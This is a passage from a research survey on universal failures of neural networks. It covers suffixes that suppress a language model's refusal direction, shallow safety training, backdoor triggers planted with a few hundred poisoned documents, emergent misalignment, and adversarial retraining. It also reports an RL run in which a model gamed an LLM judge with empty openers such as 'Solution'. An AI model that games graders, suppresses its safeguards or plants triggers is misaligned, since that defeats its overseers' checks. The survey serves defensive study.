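The result about the push is less informative than its size suggests. The researchers chose the direction because it controls refusal, so almost any string that prevents a refusal will probably reduce activity along it. The correlation doesn't explain how a string does this.

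The direction's meaning is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025, and a model's activity could still mark a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal.

In *From Stories to Features* (2026), optimized suffixes shifted activity at the last template token towards features that the researchers had labeled "harmful-content generation" and "preference-model gaming". In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. These shifts occurred before the model wrote anything. A prompt with a suffix can therefore resemble a harmless prompt along the refusal direction but differ from it along other directions.

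Optimized suffixes also seem to act differently from planted triggers, even when the model's replies have much the same meaning. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), two planted triggers changed a model's internal activity in similar ways, but the changes from an optimized suffix were less like theirs, especially in the middle and later layers. The comparison used only 16 examples, but it is some evidence that such strings don't all work through the same internal state.

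### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later used optimization instead of averaging to find more than one direction that controls refusal. They found sets of up to five orthogonal directions b₁, …, b₅ for which combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λ₅b₅ with no negative λ also controlled refusal, though less reliably as they added dimensions.

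Orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction reduced activity along another that was orthogonal to it, so they looked for pairs in which removing either direction left activity along the other nearly unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this stricter condition, and removing more of them together prevented more refusals.

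The researchers also found text suffixes that suppressed one of these independent directions. However, they used the same target replies in every search, and had generated those replies with the help of the original refusal direction. The directions may therefore be less distinct than they appear.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions and to do things the model cannot do. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. But adding almost any one of the directions made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

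The geometry makes this less surprising, because directions can be clearly different and still have a large part in common. If 11 unit vectors all have cosine 0.5 with one another, adding one of them also adds half as much along each of the other ten. By the formula given earlier for boundary normals, a vector of length 1.35 can have a component of 1 along all eleven, whereas orthogonal directions would require a length of 3.3.

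Removing directions gave a similar result. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for one kind of refusal, most refusals usually remained. When they removed a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds, 70% to 87% of the refusals disappeared, depending on the model. One direction can therefore account for most refusals if it captures what the different kinds share.

### Shallow training or a general concept

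Safety training appears to be shallow in one respect, as a bottleneck might suggest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. Given a harmful request and a harmful reply, the two models' predictions differed most at the first few tokens of the reply and much less after that.

Even in base models, starting the reply with the refusal "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin its replies.

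Ordinary training permits this shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply h₁h₂h₃… to a request x is

p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂h₃… | x, h₁).

The probability of a harmful reply is the product of its token probabilities, so training can make it tiny by reducing only p(h₁ | x), the probability of the first token. People rarely write training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never receives a penalty for how it would have continued from a harmful opening.

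Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that did contain such a turn, along with ordinary requests. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the original model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. The success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

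Shallow training thus helps suffixes work, but they don't depend on it entirely, as the blocking tests with a supplied opening also suggested. Part of the difference could be explained by the fact that a search can adapt to the retrained model, while a fixed opening can't. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the effects of current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, and presents a form of training that spreads them over a longer assessment before the model decides whether to answer.

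Even when safety training is shallow, a model can represent harm well into a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted template tokens partway through replies and recorded the model's activity there. A linear rule applied to this activity could separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer further into the reply.

The refusal direction is evidence of broad generalization. Arditi and colleagues computed it from a small set of harmful requests, and it also controlled refusals of new ones. If a model had learned a separate rule for each kind of harmful request, we would have no reason to expect one direction to control all refusals, or a suffix made for one request to work on many others. A general concept can therefore make universal failures easier to cause, because anything that suppresses the shared representation affects every request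 that depends on it.

The evidence fits a model with a fairly general representation of harmful requests but a narrow path from that representation to the reply. The retraining experiment supports this, because the 256 examples greatly reduced the model's failures but seem unlikely to have taught it a new concept of harm.

Safety training may not have created this path. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Safety training may therefore have strengthened an existing connection, though fine-tuning can also create a general internal direction.

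### Transfer between language models

A suffix that works on many requests often fails on other models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, whose title uses "universal" to mean across models, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models and found no consistent transfer. Suffixes made for Llama-2 7B failed on Llama-2 13B, and vice versa.

Suffixes from other models almost never worked on the six models whose safety training used preference optimization, which trains a model towards replies that people or a reward model rate highly. Models fine-tuned only on example replies were much more vulnerable, although several seemed about as safe as the six in ordinary tests.

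Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 base model partly on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, the new model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of unsafe requests, but optimized suffixes quickly overcame its refusals. It had learned to refuse but was less robust than the model it imitated. On four fine-tuned models of this type, suffixes optimized on 25 requests worked more often on 25 new requests than on the original ones. They also worked on requests about other topics, such as hate speech.

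The preference-trained models may be less robust than these results suggest because, as with images, an effective string may exist even when a search fails to find it. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and even suffixes made for Llama-2 13B raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Yet Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 65.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

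Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5 suffixes did on Llama 3.2. One possible reason is that Llama 3.2 is harder to attack, so a suffix that overcomes its refusals may be more than strong enough for Qwen2.5. The push away from the refusal direction again predicted success for transfer from Llama to Qwen, but too few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama for a useful analysis.

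Every model could have a bottleneck even if adversarial strings transfer poorly between models. Many chat models have a direction that controls refusal, but the tokens that suppress it may depend on each model's weights. Poor transfer counts against the idea that the strings exploit simple word associations in the training data. Llama-2 7B and 13B presumably learned from much the same text, so a string that relied on such associations should have worked on both.

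## Training experiments that create or remove a context-independent control signal

Removing the refusal direction from a finished model shows that the model depends on it, but not why training produced it. Measurements of a finished image classifier have the same limit. An experimenter who controls training can vary one factor, such as the data, and compare the resulting models. If a control signal appears only in models that trained on certain examples, those examples caused it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation inside one model, but the failures that attackers find in ordinary models may have a different cause.

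### Planted triggers

The most direct experiment is to plant the control signal in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) trained language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would write gibberish after the trigger, whatever came before it.

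The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The training sets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double the usual amount of text. Each setting was run three times, for a total of 72 models.

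Souly and colleagues then had each model continue 300 unseen texts with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 200 means roughly that each token was as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

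A plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them hardly weakens the association between the trigger and what the model writes after it.

Two other planted behaviors followed the same pattern. One was a switch from English to German in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other was compliance with harmful requests in a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The trigger phrase worked in many contexts, while phrases that merely resembled it mostly had no effect.

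Models therefore readily learn a context-independent switch when it helps them fit the training data. A web-sized training set could easily contain a few hundred documents that pair some string with some behavior by accident, so natural triggers could arise this way, but the experiment is not evidence that they do. The gibberish suffixes that searches find have probably never appeared in anyone's training data, let alone 250 times.

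### Clean examples that sharpen a switch

Whether a planted trigger works across contexts also depends on the other examples in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a trigger in a small network that could already read handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled all of them 7. The training set also contained 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels and without this patch. After training, adding the patch made the network classify almost every 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

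Every 0 to 4 in this training set had the label 7, so the network could predict that label from the digit's shape without using the patch. Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 images of 0 to 4 with correct labels and no patch. Now the network could predict the wrong labels only by using the patch, and adding the patch to 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s made it classify 60.5% of them as 7s. It made this mistake on at most 0.3% of digits without the patch. When they instead added the same number of correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s to the training set, the rate with the patch was 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the contrast between patched and unpatched 0s to 4s, not from the amount of clean data. This contrast made the effect of the patch, which had depended on the digit, largely input-agnostic.

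They found the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German, and never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists, without the original model's lists, produced at most 4% German answers.

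Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Let t be the part of the German habit that the student attributes to the task of continuing numbers, and g the part it attributes to the name. The n_p poisoned examples contain both the task and the name, while the n_c clean ones contain only the task. Training also penalizes moving away from the original model. This penalty acts like a further *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the name, none of them German. If the clean tasks match the poisoned ones exactly, the student minimizes

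n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c)t² + cg².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + n_c)t = cg, and therefore

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

An ordinary chat prompt from Michael contains the name but not the task, so g is the share of the habit that appears on such prompts. A name is a much smaller feature than a whole task and needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so *c* is much larger than *a*. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, g is 0.03 without clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples.

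Clarke and colleagues chose the model's constants for illustration, so its match with the measured 0% and 72% does not test it. The model also fails for a different student, Gemma 3 4B, which learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned examples alone, whereas in the formula g stays near 0.03 however many there are.

The formula helps reconcile these results with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. As n_c grows, g approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Their models were probably always near this limit, because ordinary text provided plenty of contrast in pretraining and, for every poisoned example, their fine-tuning sets contained a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger.

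### Triggers that work before anyone plants them

A trigger's high success rate on a poisoned model doesn't prove that the poisoning made the trigger work. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested backdoor triggers on unpoisoned image classifiers. They compared a trigger they had designed to have almost no effect on an ordinary network with one from an earlier method, ADBA. The table gives percentages for ResNet-34 classifiers. Attack success is the share of images from other classes that receive the target label.

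| Trigger and dataset | Attack success, unpoisoned | Attack success, poisoned | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 90.6 | 73.8 |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 99.97 | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| ADBA, 50 ImageNet classes | 1.2 | 90.1 | 74.1 | 27.3 |
| BackWeak, 50 ImageNet classes | 5.8 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 71.7 |

The ADBA backdoor on CIFAR-10 mostly exploited a vulnerability that the network had without poisoning. Its trigger, a universal perturbation, worked 94.4% of the time on the unpoisoned network, and poisoning added only three percentage points. When Wang and Zhao constrained the trigger until it had no effect on the unpoisoned network, its success rate on the poisoned network fell to 8.1%.

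In the BackWeak rows, by contrast, training clearly created the switch, and it could also do so with a plain, unoptimized white square. The square raised the rate of the target label by 0.6 percentage points before poisoning and succeeded 98.5% of the time afterwards.

The comparison with an unpoisoned sister model is necessary because planted and natural triggers can produce nearly identical behavior in a finished model. The behavior of the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks alone would not have shown which trigger worked without poisoning.

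### Fine-tuning that adds the same vector everywhere

In all these experiments, researchers chose the trigger. Fine-tuning can also produce an unintended context-independent signal by shifting a model's internal activity in nearly the same way on every input.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, came across a context-independent control signal while investigating how models learn to describe their own behavior. A model fine-tuned to pick the riskier of two options will later describe itself as risk-seeking, even if the training data never uses the word "risky". The model seems to have inferred something about itself from scattered examples, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

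They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with an adapter, a small trainable add-on, in a single layer. They then recorded the vector that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training prompt and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between any two of these 40 vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1. The adapter could have responded differently to every token, but it had learned to push along one line. When Wang and colleagues trained a single fixed vector in place of the adapter, the model did as well or better on the tests of out-of-context reasoning, except on a task with a backdoor, where both methods did badly. (On two of the tasks, they added the vector only at a code name such as "City 12345", so there the shift was not the same everywhere.)

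They suggest that the base model already represents the general concept, such as riskiness, and uses it for many purposes. Fine-tuning only has to move the model's activity towards that concept. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) offers some support from mathematics problems. It trained only fixed vectors, and this improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. A low-rank adapter usually closed the remaining gap, so some of what full training learns depends on the input.

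A constant shift inside a model can still produce behavior that depends on the input. In the backdoor task, the model had to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe choices otherwise. Adding a fixed vector at the last token of every prompt produced this behavior almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector seems to change what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention queries, the trigger stopped working.

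Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such shifts in 33 models that other experiments had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving bad medical advice or believing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. Amplifying this average difference made a model write about its fine-tuning topic in reply to unrelated questions. An AI agent given these results correctly identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts.

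They also tested whether the shift helps the model on its fine-tuning data. In three smaller models, they replaced the activity along the shift with the original model's activity. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text, loss fell in two of them, which means the shift had been making their predictions worse. In the third, removing the shift raised loss about as much as a control intervention did.

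### Why a general solution can cost less

A model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn a change that applies everywhere, even if that change damages its predictions on other inputs, because the fine-tuning never measures that damage. A simple calculation shows why the general change can also be smaller than a narrow one.

Suppose a layer's activity h contains a common part m of length 3 on every prompt, and financial questions add a perpendicular part f of length 1. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice has to push h by 1 along some "bad advice" direction. The layer learns a vector v and pushes h by v·h along that direction.

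On financial questions h = m + f, and gradient descent changes v only along m + f because all the training examples are financial questions. Starting from v = 0, training ends at v = (m + f)/10, which gives the required push of (9 + 1)/10 = 1. On every other prompt h = m and the push is 9/10, so the model has also learned to give bad advice at 90% strength on questions unrelated to finance.

A strictly conditional solution, v = f, also exists. Its push is 1 on financial questions and 0 on all others. This vector has length 1, compared with 0.32 for the general solution, because the whole effect comes from a faint feature and most of the activity is unused. As in the theorems on implicit bias, training tends towards a solution with small weights, which here is the general one. Adding ordinary questions with good answers changes the outcome, because they require v·m = 0, and gradient descent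 then arrives at v = f.

Real networks are more complex, but several experiments agree with the calculation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) trained small models to copy a label from earlier examples in a prompt. Only when training penalized copying in the wrong kind of prompt did the models develop an internal gate that turned copying on and off. No gate formed when half the prompts were of a different kind but copying in them was not penalized. Clarke and colleagues found that fine-tuning on risky financial advice made a model misbehave on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in general instruction data, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the constant shift, though in one model it also weakened the false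 beliefs the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

Emergent misalignment is misbehavior that spreads from narrow training to unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues compared models that had learned this general misbehavior with models that had learned to misbehave only in the narrow domain. They found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of both efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

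Zhang and colleagues looked for an accessible narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate so that training could leave one solution and settle in another. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar or lower training loss. This is only modest evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because changing the schedule doesn't reward a model for being narrow.

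The general shift is also less uniform than the calculation suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that the same fine-tuned model could score anywhere from 73 to 99 out of 100 for harmlessness, depending on the question. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found unevenness inside Llama 3.1 8B, which fine-tuning had made more likely to give in to misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. Adding the average shift from fine-tuning to the original model, at one layer, raised its rate of giving in from 18% to about 87%, while a random vector had no effect. The average shift on prompts that were not multiple-choice raised the rate only to 28%, although its cosine similarity with the effective shift was about 0.7. Two vectors with that cosine share only about half of their squared length, and the part that raised the rate seems to have been mostly specific to multiple-choice questions. Similar directions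 in different contexts are therefore weak evidence of a single signal unless someone also tests the effect of each one.

Emergent misalignment may be less robust than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this depended largely on response length. After equalizing the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Studies also disagree on whether mixing harmless data into fine-tuning prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts.

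Tests on ordinary prompts could also miss a model that has learned the conditional solution. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When harmless examples with a normal instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7% under the cheating instruction but only 4.5% under the normal one.

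### Retraining against universal perturbations

If one shared direction caused most of a classifier's universal failures, training on perturbations along it should remove them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this with VGG-F, the network their perturbations had fooled most often. They computed ten universal perturbations for it and fine-tuned it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each of about half the training images. A new perturbation computed against the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round with ten new perturbations the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did no better than the first.

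Because they searched again after each round, these figures measure whether the network was still vulnerable to universal perturbations in general, not whether the old ones still worked. The network may have learned to ignore only the ten patterns it had seen. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, think this kind of overfitting probably explains the poor results of early attempts. Similarly, a language-model judge retrained on known triggers may learn to ignore only those triggers.

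The remedy is to let the perturbations change along with the network. Mummadi and colleagues started from the fact that an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can choose the same one for every image. So a network that withstands every input-specific perturbation up to some size also withstands every universal one up to that size.

Ordinary adversarial training therefore also protects against universal perturbations, but it is stricter than this requires and lowers accuracy on clean images. Mummadi and colleagues divided each training batch into small groups and computed one perturbation per group. Groups of one give ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring the method closer to training against universal perturbations. On 200 ImageNet classes, their method made the network about three times as robust to universal perturbations and reduced clean accuracy by at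 most 5%. The universal perturbations that still fooled the network were clearly visible.

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) kept a single perturbation throughout training and updated it along with the weights at every step. The table gives the percent accuracy of each of their CIFAR-10 classifiers under a new universal perturbation made for that classifier.

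| Training | Clean images | With a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| On one-step input-specific attacks | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| On multi-step input-specific attacks | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| On a universal perturbation that keeps changing | 93.5 | 91.8 |

The last two networks both lost less than two percentage points to the new perturbation. Training on universal perturbations made the network hardly more robust than strong adversarial training did, but it preserved much more of the accuracy on clean images. This fits the argument that ordinary adversarial training demands more than necessary. It also means that a network can keep nearly all of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 while resisting small universal perturbations, which counts against the conclusion of Jetley and colleagues that giving up vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy. The two results may not conflict directly,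 because Jetley and colleagues removed whole directions from the images, while adversarial training can make a network rely less on a direction without discarding it.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) observed in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that universal perturbations produce an abnormal pattern of entropy in a network's hidden layers, which suggests that a few features dominate the prediction. They retrained networks to suppress this dominance and tested the method on seven networks and five types of universal attack. Their observation agrees with the earlier finding that a targeted universal perturbation can overwhelm the image it is added to, and gives a reason to look for a bottleneck in image classifiers as well as in language models.

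### Failures that survive or return

A planted trigger can survive retraining because clean data don't contain it, so further training on them does little to weaken the association directly. Survival doesn't by itself show that the association is deeply rooted in what the model has learned. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German switch weakened only slowly. It also weakened at different rates in models where it had originally worked almost perfectly, so we can't tell from a trigger's success rate how long it will last.

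A universal failure that returns under a new perturbation is more informative. It means that the network had other vulnerable directions, or that retraining created some, and it is evidence against a single accidental flaw in the weights. Wang and Zhao trained a classifier to label images correctly despite one strong universal perturbation, which then succeeded on only 1.5% of images. They then trained smaller networks on clean images to imitate this classifier, and the same perturbation succeeded on 84% to 88% of images in those networks. Training on clean images was enough to bring the vulnerability back, although part of the reason may be that the perturbation had been optimized to work on a smaller network too.

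The SNLI word triggers have not yet been tested by retraining a model without the suspected correlation. That test would be more conclusive if the new model were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering vector into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model for other purposes. In some runs the steered behavior disappeared, but the change to the weights remained. Fine-tuning can therefore hide a control signal without erasing it. It could also leave behind a signal that the new data no longer support, in which case a trigger would survive even though the correlation behind it was gone.

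## Universal failures from ordinary words, rare tokens and control symbols

Almost every universal perturbation and trigger described so far came from a deliberate search. A search through thousands of candidates may find something that works on almost any model, so its success could be more evidence about the search than about the model's ordinary behavior. This objection is weaker when people found a universal failure by accident, or when the string was already in the model's vocabulary.

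### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another during reinforcement learning. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and the model being trained earns a reward if the judge answers YES. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and often wrote only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted as a correct answer.

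Nobody designed this run to find flaws, although reinforcement learning is also a kind of search, because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts. The same strings also fooled judges that were not used in the run. Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them contains an answer, so every YES is an error. The table gives the false-positive rate, in percent, averaged over the ten responses. The first two datasets contain general questions, and the other three contain mathematics problems from grade-school to olympiad level.

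| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

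Acceptance rates varied widely by string and dataset, which the averages don't show. On AIME, General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned for grading, accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o accepted a colon on 24.4% of GSM8K problems but only 1.0% of AIME problems. LLaMA3-70B accepted nearly everything in this test, but it doesn't always approve. On ordinary responses, its agreement with human graders was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

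In the Qwen2.5 family, false positives became more common, then less common, then more common again as model size increased. They were rarest at 0.5 billion parameters, common at 1.5 to 3 billion, rarer at 7 to 14 billion and common again at 32 and 72 billion. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the smallest model compares strings literally, that slightly larger ones detect only rough similarity, and that the largest sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response.

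Two of their experiments bear on whether the largest models' errors come from solving the problem. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. They also had judges reason in writing and take a majority vote over five attempts, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on AIME. This difference is consistent with the explanation, because a model of that size can solve most grade-school problems but few olympiad ones.

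LLaMA3-70B fits this explanation less well, since it made the most errors on AIME, where it presumably could solve few of the problems. Perhaps some judges only check whether the reference looks like a plausible answer to the question. Either shortcut would often go unnoticed on ordinary responses, which state an answer the judge can compare with the reference, but would fail when the response contains no answer to compare.

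The exact wording matters less than it does for most optimized triggers. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and dictionary entries for phrases similar to their openers. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K problems, about as often as the original "Let's solve this problem step by step." (53.6%). It accepted "mental process" on 16.1%. Obedience is an unlikely explanation, since a colon contains no instruction.

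To fix the fault, they had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments NO. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1%, and its highest rate for any combination of string and dataset was 2.9%. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%. The judge had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases, because none of the fragments matched the test strings and the fix worked on punctuation as well as openers.

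The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement, however. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model without fine-tuning, though some of that drop may come from a different prompt. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors, including an 11.5% error rate for a blank space on NaturalReasoning. Agreement with human graders hardly changed, at 0.90 with the truncated answers and 0.91 without them.

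A learned association therefore best explains these failures, though not a simple link between a colon and the word YES. The repair changed the training data so that the model learned something different about responses without answers, and the failure nearly disappeared. This is close to the retraining test that nobody has yet done for the SNLI triggers.

### Tokens that training barely touched

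Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training, often from a different collection of text. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gives strings that are frequent in that collection their own tokens. If such a string is rare in the training text, the model gets little chance to learn what its token means. The model learns a token's input embedding only from text that contains the token, so the embedding of an unused token may stay close to its random starting value.

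Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. The models sometimes failed to repeat them, and one reply insulted Watkins. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced some of the tokens to their likely origins. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit username, and others, such as "wcsstore" and "catentry", came from shopping websites' code.

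GPT-4 had a similar problem with the string " davidjl", which it read as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" (Willison, 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*). The string has its own token, possibly because a Reddit user called davidjl123 had posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, introduced a systematic way to find such tokens. Researchers average the embeddings of vocabulary entries known never to occur in training, which shows what an untrained embedding looks like. They rank every other token by its similarity to that average, then ask the model to repeat the most similar ones. This confirmed about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained, depending on the model. For OLMo, whose training data are public, Land and Bartolo could also check the ranking against how often each token had occurred in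 training.

This search covers a finite list and, unlike a search for a trigger, doesn't optimize anything to fool the model. The explanation also differs from the five candidates introduced at the start, because the model has learned hardly any rule about the token, rather than a wrong one.

In a nearly controlled test, *MUTANT* (2025) compared two 1-billion-parameter models whose tokenizers shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the last 10% with more word fragments, and the other with multi-word expressions. The second model had far fewer tokens with embeddings like those of unused tokens, but the comparison didn't measure errors. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes under-trained tokens in code models to tokenizers that overfit to large software repositories. Variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens it studied in StarCoder2.

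Recent models still have trouble with many tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. The table gives the percentage of tokens that each model failed on, for five of the ten.

| Model | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8 | 12.4 |
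| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8 | 11.9 |

These rates are not comparable with the 0.1% to 1% from 2024, because Tang and colleagues counted every failure, whether or not the token's embedding looked untrained. A lack of training can't be the only cause of the failures, because the two Llama models have the same tokenizer, yet the larger one failed on about 6,000 fewer tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that Llama 2 models of different sizes shared only about a third of their glitch tokens.

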